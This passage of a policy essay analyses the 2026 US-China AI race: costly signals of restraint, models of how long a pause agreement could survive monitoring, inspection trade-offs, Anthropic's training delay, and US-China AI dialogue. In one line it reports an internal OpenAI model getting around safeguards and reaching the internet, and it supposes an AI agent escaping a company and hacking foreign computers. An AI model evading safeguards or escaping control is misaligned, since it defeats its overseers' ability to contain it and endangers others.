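Xiao's (2025) Columbia University doctoral dissertation, *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, uses more than 11,000 Chinese military publications to study that reaction. Xiao estimated what would have happened without AlphaGo using a synthetic control, a weighted mix of comparison cases chosen to follow the same trend before the event. After AlphaGo appeared, the Chinese military published significantly more on AI than this estimate predicted. Xiao also read what the researchers wrote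 and found that they "viewed private firms' capabilities as an extension of state capabilities" (quoted in Patell and Guest).

This is better evidence of a reaction than the timing of announcements, because Xiao had a comparison to set against the Chinese increase. But articles take little effort to write, and a military researcher who wants funding has good reason to cite a foreign success, so the increase does not show that AlphaGo changed what the Chinese military bought. Xiao's finding also concerns American power rather than American intent. Chinese researchers could conclude from a game-playing program that the United States was ahead in AI without learning anything about what Washington meant to do with its lead.

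Still, the finding answers the objection about private firms. DeepMind, a company based in London, built AlphaGo, yet Chinese military researchers treated it as information about the United States. A buildup can alarm a rival even when no government meant it as a message. American analysts view Chinese companies in much the same way. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, asserts that the Chinese Communist Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector" and treats advanced AI systems as instruments of great-power competition.

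### Whether China is running the same race

Colin Kahl, a Stanford scholar and former Pentagon official, argued in Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that the United States and China "are not converging on the same path to AI leadership." They compete in several areas, including advanced models, computing power, global standards, and AI in robots and factories, and a lead in one does not bring a lead in the others. American companies control about 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies about 10%, but Kahl thought China could gain ground by spreading cheaper models abroad and putting AI into machines. He expected an uneven balance between two AI powers rather than a victory for one. Six months earlier, Kahl and Mitre had counted at least five separate races in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*.

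Churchill's rule worked for dreadnoughts because both navies wanted them. If Kahl is right, Chinese planners have no obvious number to match when Americans build a data centre, and they might respond with factory robots or lower prices. An American who looked for a reaction only in Chinese data centres would then miss that response.

Graylin makes a stronger claim, that China is not trying to win a race to superintelligence. He compares the situation to the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. In his version, the stag is superintelligence, which the United States is chasing, while China collects hares by using ordinary AI across its economy. The comparison assumes that neither country could build superintelligence alone, but several American companies are trying to do that.

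Graylin's evidence about chips is more persuasive. After Washington allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 in China, Beijing required Chinese companies to get approval before buying it, and Graylin cites remarks by the US commerce secretary suggesting that none had been sold. A government racing to build superintelligence would probably have taken the chips. But Beijing might have been protecting Chinese chip makers for a longer contest, so its caution doesn't settle what it ultimately wants. The absence of AGI from its main AI strategy doesn't settle that either.

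Some Chinese military writers take AGI seriously. In January 2025 PLA Daily, the military's newspaper, gave a full page to an article on how AGI would change warfare. *PLA Daily Translation: Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2026) reports that a newsletter briefly noted the article that March, and that it took a year for even a partial English translation to appear, which contained errors. One article doesn't establish policy, but this one received less attention than the Soviet book *Military Strategy*, which American analysts pored over within months. Some of the uncertainty about Chinese aims may come from not reading what Chinese officers publish.

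Countries with different goals can still compete. In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng urges Beijing to win influence in third countries with open models and low prices. Washington now promotes American AI in the same markets, so the two countries would be rivals there even if China cared only about spreading its technology.

### Misunderstanding or real conflict

Sceptics agree that AI buildups are poor evidence of intent, but they draw opposite conclusions about the rivalry. Graylin thinks Washington has mistaken a largely commercial Chinese effort for a sprint to superintelligence. If so, a more accurate reading would ease the competition. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) also reject the idea of a race, because AI has no finish line and rivals quickly copy each other's advances. They still argue that faster investment "signals aggressive intent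 to the other" side. They are warning that investment can mislead a rival about its purpose, but they give no case in which Beijing has drawn that conclusion from American spending.

The other camp thinks the two governments understand each other well enough. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the Virginia institute in July, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) say that the rivalry comes from incompatible goals for the world order. They argue that Beijing is investing in technology to pursue its goals and is planning an invasion of Taiwan. On this view, Washington would gain nothing by studying Chinese data centres more carefully for signs of intent, because the disagreement would remain. They want the United States to move as fast as possible and deny China the technology it needs.

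Neither camp can prove its case by counting chips, and each could be partly right. Two governments with a real conflict over Taiwan can still misjudge what each other's data centres are for. Wohlstetter made a similar point about the superpowers. He refused to treat their arms decisions "simply" as a failure to see that they shared all their important interests. He was right that some of those interests differed, but both superpowers wanted to avoid nuclear war.

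Political conflict does not rule out an arms dialogue either, since Schelling took Soviet hostility for granted. Dodge and Hochberg themselves want American programmes that deter China, but acknowledge that the outcome depends on Beijing's calculations. Such programmes can deter only if Chinese leaders notice them and believe what the programmes indicate about American plans.

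## Whether AI restraint can be signalled and returned

A government can try to convince a rival that it will build more by starting to build, since the rival can see the spending. Convincing a rival that it will build less is harder, because the rival may suspect it of hiding a programme. Tacit bargaining may therefore be able to speed up an AI race but not slow one, unless governments add inspection or a costly signal. A costly signal is an act that others believe because a state or firm with different intentions would lose too much by imitating it.

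An unsigned pause in AI training would be harder to check than the unsigned pause in nuclear testing that Schelling discussed, which lasted almost three years. A nuclear explosion is hard to hide, so each government could usually tell whether the other was keeping to the pause. Nobody outside a data centre can see whether a new model is being trained inside.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of AI companies described the same difficulty. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to set a common pace. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

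### Promises about a decisive lead

Patell and Guest deal with the message about purpose. They ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. Their aim is to make a preventive attack on the United States less likely. They distinguish four kinds of costly signal:

- Tying hands. The state pays only if it breaks its word, for example by losing its reputation after a public promise.
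- Sunk costs. The state pays now, whatever it does later. Mobilizing troops is partly a cost of this kind.
- Installment costs. The state commits itself to paying later, again whatever it does, as with the upkeep of a base abroad.
- Reducible costs. The state pays now but recovers the money by behaving well. It might place assets with a third party that would keep them if it turned aggressive.

A public promise is the easiest of these to make, but it may achieve little. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the United States would lose 10 by breaking the promise and gain 100 by exploiting a decisive lead. A peaceful American government makes the promise and keeps it. An aggressive one also makes it, because it may put off a Chinese attack, but later breaks it for a net gain of 90. Since both governments make the same promise, Chinese leaders can't tell from it which one they face.

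If the penalty were above 100, an aggressive government would keep its promise. The promise would then protect China, but China still could not infer American intentions from it, because both kinds of government would make it. In Patell and Guest's model, a promise can distinguish the two only if an aggressive government would rather fight at once than hold a lead it could not use.

Sunk and installment costs are worse signals of restraint. An aggressive state gains more than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive attack, so it will accept at least as high a cost to look harmless, and that cost doesn't restrain it afterwards. Reducible costs do give it a reason to behave. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them. But the chips at risk would have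 to be enormously valuable to outweigh world dominance, and a state with a decisive lead might take them back by force.

AI makes all of these signals harder to believe. Patell and Guest describe a power shift problem, in which a penalty that looks heavy today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. They also describe a type shift problem, in which a country's intentions change. This can happen because an election replaces the people who made a promise, or because the prospect of dominance changes what those people want.

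A stronger approach is to remove the option of aggression. The United States could build AI systems that lack the dangerous abilities or reliably refuse to use them against other countries. It could also build weapons that fire only after an attack, or that shut down on entering a rival's airspace. Patell and Guest think the airspace rule is easier to make trustworthy, because a weapon only has to determine its location, while judging whether an attack has begun is difficult and open to deception. China would still have to believe that the restrictions work, that nobody will remove them, and that no unrestricted system exists elsewhere. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, so even an honest government could not offer the full guarantee.

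Measures meant to reassure rivals about a state's aims can also give them unwelcome signs of what it plans to build. Patell and Guest propose that the Pentagon tighten oversight of secret weapons programmes that use AI, but they concede that this could suggest to rivals that such weapons are on the way.

Their answer to these problems is that a rival will probably be unsure whether the other side will get a decisive lead, which makes the rival easier to reassure. Suppose that China would lose 100 from American domination and 30 from a preventive war. China then gains from attacking only if it puts the chance of domination above 30%. If Chinese leaders are sure that the United States will get a decisive lead, the United States has to persuade them that the chance of its exploiting that lead is below 30%. If they think there is only an even chance of such a lead, it has to persuade them only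 that the chance of its exploiting one is below 60%, and a modest signal might be enough to do that.

This is the best argument for trying to signal restraint, but the advantage may not last. If American AI pulls visibly ahead, Chinese leaders will have less reason to doubt that a decisive lead is possible, and Washington will need stronger signals just as the power shift problem makes them harder to send.

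### How long a pause could hold

Inspection is the other way to make restraint believable, and its value depends on how quickly a cheater could benefit. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower that agree to pause the development of more capable AI. The follower advances through its own research and by copying what the leader has learned. In the simplest version, the follower closes a gap *G* at a speed of *a* + δ*G*, where *a* is its own research and δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. If the leader halts, the follower catches up after ln(1 + *u*)/δ months, where *u* = δ*G*/*a* is the ratio of copying to own research at that moment.

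Copying slows as the follower runs out of things to copy. In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from copying, so it needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

If both countries pause, the gap stays fixed, but they keep adding compute, which in the example doubles every six months. A follower that cheats later in the pause therefore has more compute and catches up sooner. This shortens the response window, the time a state has to act after a rival secretly breaks an agreement and before the rival's gain becomes decisive. After two years, the window has shrunk from 12 months to 5.74 months.

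Gan then asks whether both countries would still want the agreement. A mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each before monitoring costs, and an open race is worth 1.0. Cheating is worth 3.2 without a timely response, but only 1.0 if it is caught in time, because the race follows. If the chance of being caught in time is about 32%, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, so a country gains nothing over keeping to the pause. Inspection can therefore deter cheating even if it would usually fail to catch it in time.

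A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring to keep the same chance of detection. If discoveries arrive at random at an average rate of *m* a month, inspectors catch a cheat within *w* months with probability 1 − e^(−*mw*), so halving the window doubles the rate they need. Neither country will accept monitoring that reduces its payoff by more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating. In the example, the reduction reaches 1.5 when the window falls to 6.89 months.

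| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring (a race is worth 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.638 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.699 |

The agreement can last through month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, when too little of the planned three-year pause remains for a country that cheats to catch up before the leader restarts. If the cost doubles, the two countries never agree.

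Rivals that are closer together have less time. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement could begin at the baseline monitoring cost. Gan models countries, but the same logic suggests that a pause would be especially hard to police among leading American companies, which are often only months apart.

These dates illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan chose the values of cooperating and cheating, and took the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model also counts a follower as the winner once it passes the frozen leader. In the main example, though, the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced AI first, in month 39.6, so cheating benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

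The shrinking window is a more robust result than any of the dates, and it distinguishes the AI race from Schelling's missile race. Missile forces took years to build, so a government could usually respond to a new programme before the balance changed much. In Gan's example a government has months to respond, and fewer each year, even though the visible gap stays the same. The window shrinks because compute is growing, and it would stop shrinking if both countries also stopped adding compute. Gan takes that growth as given, but an agreement could limit it.

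### What inspection gives away

Gan counts only the financial cost of monitoring. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that inspection is also a security risk, because a state may have to prove its compliance by letting its rival see things that would help the rival attack it. They argued that this is why arms control is so rare. Schelling had met the same problem with missile counts. If Coe and Vaynman are right, a state may refuse inspections it could easily afford.

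AI might escape the problem because inspectors don't need to check the things a company needs to hide. A large data centre's location, unlike a missile's, is usually not worth keeping secret. Inspectors could count its chips and measure its power use without seeing a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project that Gan uses as a test case, would have both countries declare their compute and train models only in audited data centres.

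Counting chips would not be enough for every agreement. A pause on new training that still allowed companies to serve customers would require inspectors to know what the chips were doing, which takes them closer to the secrets. The argument that AI inspection can avoid Coe and Vaynman's problem is therefore much weaker for limits on how compute is used than for limits on its amount. Patell and Guest discuss built-in hardware devices that could enforce limits on what AI systems can do, but cite an estimate that the technology may need several more years. Plan A would also make research transparent, but in Gan's model faster copying helps the follower catch up, so openness meant to reassure the leader could shorten its time to respond.

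### Anthropic slows down

The companies partly tested this in the autumn of 2026. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for the industry to slow the pace at which it makes AI more capable. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had already dissented. Anthropic also unilaterally offered a form of inspection by giving outside evaluators permanent access to the company, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026).

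On 30 November Amodei went further, announcing that Anthropic would delay the main training run for its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January, and use the time to improve security and alignment. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. More than 100 technical staff were moving to safety and security work.

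The delay was a weaker signal than it sounded. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. Lifland thought the estimate slightly too low. Even so, a company determined to win could have accepted a setback that small. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited in Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026), though one morning's price is poor evidence of what a delay costs.

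The 14-day wait attracted more ridicule than the training delay but may be the bigger sacrifice. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared Anthropic's wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour near a cliff in fog. Lifland's group estimated that if Anthropic kept to the 14 days throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, several times the effect of the training delay. A competitor cannot see whether Anthropic is observing the wait, but evaluators inside the company might be able to confirm it.

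Critics also questioned the company's purpose. In September, Karpf (2026) had pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Axios reported in December that Trump's adviser David Sacks had called the legislation Amodei proposed alongside the delay "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. A competitor who agrees with Sacks will see the delay as part of a campaign for favourable rules and will have little reason to copy it.

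No rival had announced a matching delay by early December. On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders published *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), which supports limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI's essay also proposed shared safety standards. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, but Lotz attributes that to an internal model that got around safeguards and reached the internet. The day before Amodei's announcement, according to Constantin, Google DeepMind credited AI self-improvement for its latest model's progress. A few days is too short to rule out reciprocity, since a company would need longer to rearrange a training schedule.

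Amodei also gave rivals little to reciprocate. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was unhappy with its own progress by January, but he did not tie the length of the delay to what OpenAI or Google did, whereas Churchill had tied British shipbuilding to Germany's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he relies instead on what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. This could spread a practice without threats or conditions, but the evidence is his own hiring experience, and a company gives up less by copying a safety practice than by losing weeks of training.

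A reader in Beijing, however, could reasonably conclude from the same essay that American companies might slow down a little but intended to stay ahead. Amodei rejected a general pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and his plan combines talks with China and continued export controls. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research first, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then negotiate an international slowdown. That signal would require a much larger sacrifice and leave the United States exposed. In Gan's example, if the leader stopped alone, the follower would catch up within 12 months.

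### Washington and Beijing talk

The United States and China have made more progress on communicating than on restraint. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. The channel resembles the hot line that Schelling considered useful but minor. It commits neither country to build less, but if an AI agent escaped from an American company and broke into Chinese computers, American officials could use it to explain that this was an accident before Beijing took it for an attack.

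Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and this time they seem to have touched on how each country would use it. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

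The November understandings are more ambitious than the September channel but much harder to rely on. The 1963 understanding about weapons in orbit was at least backed by a published resolution. Trump, Bessent and the Chinese government have each described the Shenzhen talks differently, so either side could later deny agreeing to what the other remembers. A breach would also be difficult to detect, because neither government can see whether a human made the final decision inside the other's military command.
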